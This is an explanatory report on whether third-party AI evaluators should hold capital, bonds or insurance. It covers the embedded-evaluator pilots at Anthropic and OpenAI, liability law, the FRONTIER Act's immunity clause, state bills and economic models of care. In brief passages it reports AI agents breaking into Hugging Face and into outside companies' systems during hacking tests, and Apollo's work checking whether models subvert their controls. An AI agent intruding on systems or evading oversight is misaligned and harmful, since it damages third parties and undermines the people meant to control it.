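# Capital requirements and bonding for third-party AI evaluators and auditors

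## Who evaluates AI systems for others, and what does it mean to put money behind the verdict?

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests, audits or certifies an AI system or the company that develops it. Governments have begun to rely on evaluators because AI companies hold most of the evidence about the advanced systems they build. Capital requirements and bonding rules are meant to ensure that a firm whose judgement others rely on has money available when that judgement proves wrong. Banks, insurers and building contractors already work under these rules. No government appears to have written such rules for AI evaluators, so most of the evidence about the idea comes from older trades. Before applying those trades' rules to AI evaluation, it helps to know who the evaluators are, who hires them, and what their mistakes could cost.

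### The evaluators and their customers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is probably the best-known tester. It measures what AI models can do and reviews the risk reports that developers write about themselves. A tester of this kind delivers results and a written interpretation of them. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes the usual arrangement, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a model and report a claim or an assessment about one capability or risk. Developers invite METR in, but according to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no compensation for the work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers meter a model's use. Donations fund METR.

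Specialist security firms like Pattern Labs ask narrower questions, such as whether a model could help someone break into computers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed Pattern Labs, METR and Apollo Research (a lab that looks for deceptive behaviour in models) among the outside testers it had worked with, and said that its assessors received early versions of its o3 model. These firms also deliver test results, which OpenAI reports "where possible and relevant" in the document it publishes with a new model.

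Accenture is the current example among accounting and consulting firms. Anthropic is working on a partnership with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to cover model evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's announcement of the partnership as a case of a developer commissioning and paying for evaluation.

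Accounting firms traditionally produce an audit opinion, a formal statement on whether a company's claims meet a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an equivalent for AI, a report in a standard format that gives the audit's scope, its conclusions, the reasoning behind them and how much confidence a reader should place in them. They grade that confidence in four levels and put the best current practice at the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

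An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an evaluator that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI systems or developers. So far, IVOs exist mostly in statute. California has passed a law under which a state agency will designate IVOs, but the law does not require developers to hire one. Connecticut has a pilot for up to five. An IVO's product is most like a certificate. In the design that Kalkar and colleagues favour, the IVO decides whether a system meets set requirements and records which version it examined, for which uses, and what it left out. A pass would not carry over to the next version.

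The developer makes most of the choices, whatever the kind of evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues write that the leading companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In the same piece, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares the arrangement with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

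A tester that takes no fee avoids part of this problem because it has no contract income to protect, but it still needs the developer to grant access for future tests. It also has to ask its donors to fund any reserve it holds and any insurance it buys.

### The promise to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies were under pressure after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, over the summer. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the two have since joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

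Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that it had given a METR team access to its internal systems. Reuters reported the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

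According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic likens the scheme to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference here is that banks do not pick their examiners.

METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came from work that began before the embedding scheme and is separate from it. The report gives METR's overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended them by saying that the details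 were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Its pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. The four have rather different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to see whether models try to subvert the controls on them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will run two assessments around OpenAI's largest training run of one type, while Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

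Transluce, a non-profit, sets out the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks of access, but OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant further access. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

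Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but argues that it falls short of Altman's September pledge. That seems right, at least for Transluce, which describes its access as not comparable to "employee-level". OpenAI responds in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

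The argument so far has been about access and publication. The terms that Transluce published cover both, along with pay, staffing and disputes, but not who pays if the assessment is wrong or if the assessors cause damage while they have inside access.

### A lender that pays part of the loss

Mortgage finance offers one example of putting money behind a verdict. Suppose a guarantor, perhaps a government agency, promises investors they will get their money back on a certain class of mortgages. The guarantor cannot read every application, so it lets approved lenders decide which loans qualify. In return, each lender agrees to pay part of any loss.

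Suppose a lender approves a $10 million loan on a block of flats. The borrower defaults before repaying any of it, and the building sells for $7 million, leaving a $3 million loss. If the lender's loss share is one third, the lender pays $1 million and the guarantor pays $2 million. A delegated risk-bearer is a firm that, like this lender, makes decisions on behalf of a guarantor or insurer and carries part of any resulting loss.

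All this depends on the lender still having $1 million when the bill arrives, which may be years after it earned its fee. Money that a firm commits in advance for this purpose is its backing. The basic forms, which an evaluator could use alone or in combination, are these:

- Capital is what a firm owns beyond what it owes, and it absorbs losses first.
- A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay a named beneficiary if the firm fails in a duty, with a right to recover the money from the firm afterwards.
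- Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a premium and pays covered losses itself; professional indemnity insurance, the version for professionals, pays claims for negligent work.
- A guarantee is a promise by someone else, such as a parent company, to pay what the firm owes if the firm does not.

Part of the mortgage arrangement fits AI evaluators well. A government that relies on them is in a position similar to the guarantor's, since it cannot inspect every system and must trust a firm that has seen the evidence. An evaluator's mistake may also surface long after its work is done. A rule could require the evaluator to pay a set share of some defined loss, as the lender does.

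An AI evaluator judges risk as a lender does, but it makes no loan. A loan has a face value, so the lender knows from the start roughly how much it can lose. Both sides can recognise a default, and records of past loans show how often defaults happen. The lender also has a financial stake in what it judged. An evaluator sells an opinion and owns no part of the AI system, and the possible harm has no set dollar value. If harm does follow, people will argue about whether the verdict contributed to it, because the developer built the system, a user may have abused it, and the version that did the damage may not be the one the evaluator saw. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks of being accurate.

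A lender also has more control over evidence than Transluce does. It can demand the borrower's papers and refuse the loan if they do not arrive. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and report publicly that OpenAI declined, but its published terms give it no power to hold up a release. It would be hard to justify making an evaluator pay for missing a fact that the developer withheld.

The most fundamental difference may be that the AI case has no guarantor. In the mortgage example, a guarantor has already promised to cover the investors' losses, and the loss share only splits losses that the guarantor would otherwise bear alone. An evaluator's verdict comes with no such promise to the public. A rule requiring evaluators to put money behind their verdicts would therefore have to specify whose losses count, which the mortgage contract settles in advance.

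### Losses that backing might cover

Testing itself can cause harm. In 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A tester has to let a model try to hack to find out whether it can, so an outside evaluator running similar tests would face a similar risk. An evaluator could also leak a developer's secrets. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR's team because it fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for other companies. Whether the victim is a website's owner or the developer, the damage comes from something the evaluator did, which makes this the most familiar of the possible claims, much like one for an accident on a building site.

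Harm that follows a wrong verdict is harder to handle. An evaluator may pass a system that later injures people or businesses, or wrongly fail a safe one and cost its developer months of sales. It also isn't always clear whether the evaluator is at fault. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, with a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and they disclosed in their report that they rated the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. If one of their conclusions later proved false, it would be hard to call them negligent, given the time they had and the warning they gave. A bond or capital requirement that covers wrong verdicts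 therefore needs some way to distinguish careless verdicts from careful ones that later prove wrong.

An evaluator may also fail mid-engagement, for example by running out of money or losing its licence. Someone then has to find a substitute, get its staff through the developer's approval process and repeat any work the first team cannot hand over. This loss is easier to estimate than the harm from a wrong verdict, because it is roughly the price of redoing the work plus the cost of the delay. For an engagement like Apollo Research's, the delay could last four months. Substitutes may also be scarce. METR has a team inside Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI, so its collapse would interrupt work at both companies.

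These losses can also happen together. A claim large enough to bankrupt an evaluator, perhaps over a break-in during a test, would leave its other clients with unfinished assessments. If a single sum of money backs everything the evaluator does, the first claimant could take all of it.

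## What does an evaluator owe today if its verdict is wrong?

Ordinary contract and negligence law determines what an AI evaluator owes today for a wrong verdict, and in the United States that is probably not much. California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026 but does not require them to hold capital, a bond or insurance. A bill in Congress would protect licensed evaluators from nearly all claims over the worst disasters. The European Union requires insurance, but its rule does not cover the firms that test the most advanced models.

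### Claims under ordinary law

The developer that hired the evaluator has the most straightforward claim because they have a contract. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 to test a model and carelessly fails it, and the delay costs the developer $50 million in sales. Professional firms usually limit what a client can recover, often to the fee or a small multiple of it. If the cap equals the fee, the developer recovers $500,000 and bears the other $49.5 million. METR charges nothing, so a cap set at its fee would leave the developer unable to recover anything.

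Liability caps bind only the people who agreed to them, and in California a contract can't excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury.

Someone who lost money by relying on a verdict, but had no contract with the evaluator, would find it harder to sue, under rules that American courts set in cases about company accounts. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had advanced money to a rubber importer after seeing a balance sheet that the importer's auditor had certified, and the importer turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court refused to let the lender sue the auditor for carelessness, though the lender could still sue for fraud. The judges worried that one mistake could otherwise leave an auditor owing unlimited sums to any number of strangers.

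California's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), where investors had relied on an audit of a computer maker that later went bankrupt. Under *Bily*, only the client can sue over a carelessly conducted audit. An outsider can sue over a careless misstatement in the audit report only if the auditor intended that person, or a limited group, to rely on it. A report that METR posts publicly has no such limited audience, so an investor who bought a developer's shares after reading it would probably have no claim unless METR had lied. A government agency that commissioned the report would have a better argument.

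People who suffer physical harm have stronger grounds to sue. Many American courts follow a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law. Under this rule, anyone who carelessly does work that they should recognise as necessary to protect others can owe damages to a stranger who gets hurt, even if they worked for free. The stranger has to show either that the carelessness increased the danger, that the evaluator had taken over a safety duty the developer owed, or that the harm came from someone relying on the work.

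Each of these could be hard to show against an AI evaluator. Transluce has no power to delay a release at OpenAI, so a victim may be unable to prove that a better assessment would have prevented the model's release. The victim would also have to show that the evaluator fell short of what a competent professional would have done, and the profession has few agreed standards for judging that.

### Harm during a test

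A company harmed by the test itself doesn't need to have relied on the evaluator's report. In 2026, models entered outside companies' systems during tests run with Irregular, the security firm formerly called Pattern Labs. A company in that position has to show whose carelessness let the model in, which depends on who built the test environment, who ran it and who was supposed to monitor it. A court could hold the developer, the tester or both responsible.

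The contract between developer and tester may then determine who ends up paying, because either can promise to cover the other's losses. Such a promise from the developer is valuable to a small tester, but it also makes the tester financially dependent on the company it is testing, which conflicts with the independence it offers as its selling point.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to try to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. People who suffer losses in a test also have reason to sue the developer first, because it usually has far more money than the tester. Evaluators may therefore owe less in practice than in law, at least while there is a rich developer to sue.

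### Immunity in the federal bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and had not advanced further by 9 September. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would require the largest AI developers to hire an IVO licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

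Section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar anyone from suing a licensed IVO, under federal or state law, for a loss that results from or relates to the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

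The immunity would cover carelessness of any degree. Because it applies to "all claims for loss", it would probably also stop a developer that had compensated victims from recovering part of the money from its IVO. The IVO need only have held a licence when it made the assessment, so an IVO that lost its licence because of a disaster would still be immune from claims over that disaster.

The one exception is for death or serious physical injury that an IVO causes by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the PREP Act, a public health law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products from liability. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.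 Recklessly skipping an important test would not meet this definition.

The procedure narrows the exception further. A victim would have to prove both the misconduct and the causal link by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. An IVO that had met its obligations under the bill and followed the Under Secretary's regulations and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The victim also could not demand internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. Most evidence of what an IVO knew and intended is in those documents, and the public would see only a redacted version of its report.

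Property losses fall outside the exception. Suppose an IVO knowingly hides a failed test, and the model later carries out a cyberattack that destroys $3 billion of property without physically injuring anyone. The owners could sue the developer but not the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting material facts in a report, but its civil penalties of up to $1 million a day apply only to developers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the IVO's licence, and prosecutors might charge it under the general law against lying to federal agencies, but neither action would compensate the owners.

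There is a reasonable case for some protection, since a single loss above the bill's threshold would probably bankrupt any evaluator that works on AI today, and a firm facing that risk might decline the work. The sponsors seem worried about having too few IVOs, since the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many there are and what keeps others from entering the market. But the PREP Act pairs its immunity with a federal fund for people who suffer serious injuries, and none of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections creates such a fund. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention the immunity.

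This threshold also has the odd effect that an IVO could owe money for an incident that does $900 million of damage, where ordinary negligence law seems to apply, but is immune if the damage reaches $1.1 billion. The cutoff is itself uncertain, because the bill defines a catastrophic *risk* by how much damage it could do. An IVO could argue that such a risk has materialised whenever the feared kind of attack happens, even if the damage falls below the threshold.

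It is also unclear whether the definition covers an accident during the IVO's own testing. It covers harm from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the bill does not count giving someone access mainly to evaluate a model as deployment. An IVO whose test caused a billion-dollar break-in would presumably argue that the test was part of development.

Other evaluators might get no protection. The bill would require a larger group of developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own safety frameworks. That auditor would not need a licence, so the immunity would not cover it. Specialist subcontractors might not be covered either. The bill has them "stand in the place of" the IVO and take on its obligations, but the immunity clause mentions only IVOs. A small biosecurity firm that does one part of an assessment could have more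 legal exposure than the large IVO that hired it.

Section 3(c) requires a license applicant to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for its methods, its staff and the corrective action it would prescribe, but doesn't require it to show that it has any money. The Under Secretary could perhaps add a financial test, since the bill allows any other rules "reasonably necessary" to administer the licensing system. Such a test would make most sense for losses the immunity doesn't cover, such as the cost of replacing an IVO that fails partway through its work.

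Revocation comes closer to a penalty for being wrong. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to reach the bill's standard of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. It would otherwise lose its licence even if it had worked carefully and missed something that nobody could have found. Recklessness, however, would not remove an IVO's immunity.

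The bill would also bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits, independent verification or incident reporting, according to the summary from Trahan's office. The summary lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples of such laws. A state rule that applied only to evaluators, such as a bond requirement, might survive, because the summary describes a ban on obligations for developers. General negligence law would also survive, except where the immunity overrides it. The effect on Connecticut's pilot for IVOs would depend on whether the pilot places any duty on developers.

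### California's registry and designations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither gives evaluators immunity, and neither makes them hold money.

The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. An auditor must describe its methods, list any certifications and follow rules on independence, but it does not have to show assets or insurance. Anyone can report misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency. After finding a violation and giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, the agency can remove the auditor from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. Accountants and accounting firms answer to their existing licensing board instead.

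The law gives injured people no new right to sue, but it may help those who sue under ordinary negligence law. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years and sign a statement that they followed the law's requirements. They must also describe anything within the scope of the audit that they did not assess. This disclosure could also help the auditor, since it is hard to call a gap careless if the auditor disclosed it in the report.

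The second law, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the agency designate auditors as IVOs. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and independence. These are minimum criteria, so the agency seems free to add a financial one. Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that brought the deadline for publishing the criteria forward to 1 May 2027, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The agency could therefore ask for insurance or a bond within months, without a new law.

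Earlier drafts would have given a private verdict much more legal weight. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes one in which the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. In the final law, the fact that an audit took place is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The law firm thinks courts may count an audit in the developer's favour, but it calls the meaning of the phrase unclear.

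California may soon go further. The executive order also called for recommendations, which the agency published on 16 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would assess major developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the state would be able to revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise. A proposed surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors would fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing service, rather than compensation for victims.

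The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. This could affect liability as well as independence. A developer that hires its own auditor can accept a low cap on damages in return for a low price. If the state assigned the auditor, it could set the cap itself or refuse to allow one.

None of this is binding. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

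### Revocation after harm in Minnesota

Under the Minnesota Legislature's bill *SF 4636* (March 2026), an IVO would choose which risks it wants a licence to verify and propose an acceptable level for each. If a model it had verified then caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, the state's commerce commissioner would have to revoke the licence, but could first give the IVO a chance to "cure" the problem. It isn't clear how an IVO could cure a harm that has already happened, though it could perhaps correct the method that missed it.

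Revocation is a severe penalty because it doesn't depend on fault, so a careful IVO could lose its whole business over one bad outcome. An IVO that verified fifty models would also be more exposed than one that verified two, even if its work on each was equally good. But the loss is limited to the value of the business, so an IVO that was about to close anyway would have little to lose. Revocation would also pay the victims nothing.

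Those victims could also find it harder to recover from anyone else. The bill contains a presumption against liability, much like the one California dropped. It would apply in a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage if a licensed IVO had verified the model for the risk that caused the harm. Unlike the California draft, the Minnesota text does not limit the presumption to developers, so an IVO might also use it.

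Under this bill, an IVO's verdict would weaken a victim's case against the developer, even if the verdict was wrong. It is hard to defend weakening that case without making sure that the IVO could pay instead, yet the bill does not require IVOs to have capital, a bond or insurance. The commissioner could ask applicants for "any other information", which might include proof of insurance, but the bill does not make insurance a condition of the licence.

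### Insurance in the European Union

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate" liability insurance for their assessments. Notified bodies are organisations that a national authority has designated to check certain high-risk products before they go on sale. The insurance requirement does not apply if the body's member state assumes the liability under national law or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. The article sets no minimum amount of cover and does not require a bond or a given level of capital.

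The rule covers only some AI, because notified bodies mainly assess AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, along with some biometric systems. Developers of many other high-risk systems do their own assessments. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under a separate part of the Act that does not use notified bodies, so METR and Apollo Research would not need this insurance to test them.

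The Act also lets national law determine when an injured person can sue a notified body. This limits the insurance's value, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. Any insurance rule in the United States would have the same limit if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written. Even if an IVO bought a very large policy, the insurer would have nothing to pay after most catastrophes.

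## Why would an evaluator with money at stake be more careful?

A firm has more reason to avoid mistakes if it has to pay for them. Economic research, mostly on accidents, banks and auditors, suggests that an evaluator's stake can be far smaller than the harm an AI system might do, as long as it is large compared with the cost of doing the job properly. The stake only encourages care if someone can show that a verdict was wrong and then collect the money.

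### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that this weakens the firm's incentive to avoid harm. A firm that owns $30,000 has no more reason to avoid causing $100,000 of harm than $30,000 of harm, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose an evaluator with $2 million is examining a model that could do $100 million of damage. After a basic examination, there is a 3% chance that the evaluator will pass the model and the damage will follow. An extra test that costs $50,000 would cut the chance to 2%. The test is worth its price to society because it prevents $1 million of damage on average. But if the evaluator has to pay for the damage, it can lose at most its $2 million. The test therefore reduces its average loss by only $20,000, and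 it saves money by skipping the test.

Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm an accident would cause, and *y* the firm's assets. The best *x* for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, but a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The smaller *y* is, the less the firm spends on care.

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes on too much risky work. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An evaluator with few assets might accept a biosecurity assessment that it lacks the staff to do well, since it is sure of the fee and can't lose much.

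So far, the evaluator has faced strict liability, so it owes money for the damage however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it owes money only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the extra test, an evaluator that runs it owes nothing, while one that skips it has a 3% chance of losing $2 million, an average loss of $60,000. The test costs $50,000, so running it is now cheaper than skipping it. A clear standard can therefore make even an evaluator with little money careful.

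Negligence does not always produce more care than strict liability, though. Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort that uses up no money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) finds that strict liability produces more care when care costs money, as staff and computing do for an evaluator. A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so care is effectively cheaper for it. This effect is small when accidents are unlikely.

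### A minimum level of assets or compulsory insurance

Firms with few assets tend not to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the firm with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium would go towards losses it could never have paid itself. A government that wants such firms to bear more of the cost therefore has to impose a rule. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two obvious rules.

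A minimum asset rule keeps out the firms with the least to lose. It doesn't change how careful the remaining firms are, and it excludes some firms with few assets whose work is worth more than the risk it creates. In Shavell's model, the best minimum is always lower than the full harm, because a firm whose assets fall just short of the harm already takes nearly the right amount of care. Excluding that firm would prevent very little harm and lose its useful work.

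Compulsory insurance lets in poorer firms but makes them pay for more of the risk. Suppose a firm with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, it expects to lose $1,000. If it must buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is about $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is and price the policy accordingly, cutting the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9% saves the firm $500 in premium, compared with $100 in expected losses without insurance. When insurers can observe care, the best insurance rule does better than the best asset rule.

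When insurers can't observe how careful a firm is, insurance may make the firm less careful. The insurer pays claims that the firm would otherwise have paid, and the premium leaves the firm with less to lose. In one of Shavell's examples, some parties have assets of 20 and others have 50, an accident does 100 of harm, and spending 2.49 on care cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. Care saves the richer parties 2.50 on average, slightly more than it costs, so they take it. It saves the poorer parties only 1, so they don't. An asset minimum of 50 therefore admits only the careful parties. An insurance rule could keep the poorer parties out only by requiring assets and cover of more than 86 in total. The premium for that much cover would leave the richer parties with about 46 to lose, and they would stop taking care too.

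An insurer today would probably struggle to judge how careful an evaluator has been, since it would presumably see only the redacted report unless the developer agreed to show it more. For now, this favours requiring evaluators to risk some of their own money, even if insurance covers the rest.

Either rule would be hard on a non-profit. Shavell points out that ordinary firms can borrow against future profits to pay for insurance, but METR, as a non-profit, has no future profits to borrow against.

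He also finds that these rules tend to do more harm than good when a firm's only potential victims are its own customers, because customers can weigh the risk before they buy. A developer can weigh the risk before it hires an evaluator, but the people a model might injure can't do so, which gives them a stronger claim to the evaluator's capital or bond than the developer has.

### How large the stake has to be

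Holmstrom and Tirole (1997), in *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector*, asked when a bank will monitor a company it helps finance. In their model, the company's managers may run a project badly for their own benefit. The bank can prevent the worst of this by spending *c* on monitoring, but nobody else can check whether it did. It receives *R* if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. Monitoring is therefore worthwhile for the bank only if *R* times the resulting rise in the chance of success is at least *c*.

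The same reasoning works for an evaluator. The symbols are:

- *S* is the evaluator's stake, meaning the money it loses if its verdict proves wrong.
- *c* is the cost of doing the work properly.
- *q*₀ is the chance of losing the stake if the evaluator skips the work.
- *q*₁ is the chance of losing the stake if it does the work.

The fee makes no difference here because the evaluator receives it either way. Skipping the work costs the evaluator *q*₀*S* on average. Doing the work costs *c* + *q*₁*S*. The evaluator therefore has a reason to do the work properly if

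*c* + *q*₁*S* ≤ *q*₀*S*

which rearranges to

*S* ≥ *c* / (*q*₀ − *q*₁).

In the earlier example, with strict liability, *S* has to be at least $5 million, a twentieth of the possible damage. The formula does not include the size of the damage, so a fairly small evaluator could have enough at stake to make its verdict credible, even on a model that might do billions of dollars of damage.

The formula covers only a single, known piece of work, but evaluators also decide how far to investigate. Shavell argues that a firm stops when more care would no longer protect its own money. If no standard defines how much investigation is enough, an evaluator would investigate as far as society would want only if its stake equaled the full harm. The evaluator needs less money at stake the more precisely someone else specifies the tests.

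The required stake also becomes enormous if careful work barely changes the evaluator's chance of losing it. That could happen because the tests are poor or because the developer ignores the results. The bank in the economic model can stop the managers' worst behaviour, but an evaluator like Transluce can only warn. If it had to pay whenever an AI model did harm, it could lose its stake even after giving a correct warning. It makes more sense for the payment to depend on whether the verdict was right.

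Holmstrom and Tirole stress that the bank's incentive comes from the payment it stands to lose, rather than from the capital it puts in. Similarly, a deposit has no effect on an evaluator's work if the evaluator is certain to get it back. In principle, a bonus for verdicts that hold up would work as well as a penalty for those that don't. But the bonus would have to be as large as *S*, so whoever paid it would usually pay far more than the work cost. Making the evaluator put in its own money avoids much of that expense.

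Copying the bank's position exactly would be a mistake, because the bank gains when the company does well. An evaluator in the same position would own part of the developer and profit from approving a lucrative release.

Holmstrom and Tirole also note that monitors would need no capital of their own if their projects' results were unrelated. A monitor with many unrelated projects can use its earnings from the successes to guarantee its work on the failures. This would be little help to an evaluator that applies the same methods to a handful of similar models, since one blind spot could make all its verdicts wrong.

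### Future fees as a bond

An evaluator may have something to lose even without a capital rule. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that an auditor's future income acts as a bond. Once an auditor knows a client's business, it can do later audits more cheaply than a newcomer, so it can earn more than its costs. The client then has some power over the auditor because it can threaten to leave. But an auditor caught giving in to one client could also lose others. An auditor with a hundred clients therefore has more to lose by giving in than an auditor with two, and DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms are more independent.

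Ronald Dye's 1993 model of auditing includes the auditor's existing wealth. A rich auditor can lose more in court than a poor one, so it has more reason to work carefully.

In the formula, *S* can include both the money the evaluator would have to pay and the future profits it would lose. If an evaluator needs $5 million at stake and would lose $3 million of future profit after a wrong verdict, its backing only has to supply the other $2 million.

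The threat of losing future business probably does little to make most AI evaluators careful. Only a few developers build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that loses one client can't easily make up for it by keeping the trust of many others. If new evaluators enter the market and push fees down to cost, there will be no future profit to lose. METR has no fees to lose, and although its donors might punish it for a wrong verdict, developers might also withdraw its access over a correct one.

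*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews other reasons why the risk to its reputation may not keep a gatekeeper careful. A gatekeeper is a private firm that can block a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Outsiders often can't tell when a gatekeeper has failed, and a single client's fees can be worth more than its reputation, especially if it expects to close soon. Langenbucher adds that start-ups in AI auditing have little reputation to lose and may compete by being lenient, while established accounting firms have plenty to lose but may also sell consulting to the companies they audit.

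### Where the argument could fail

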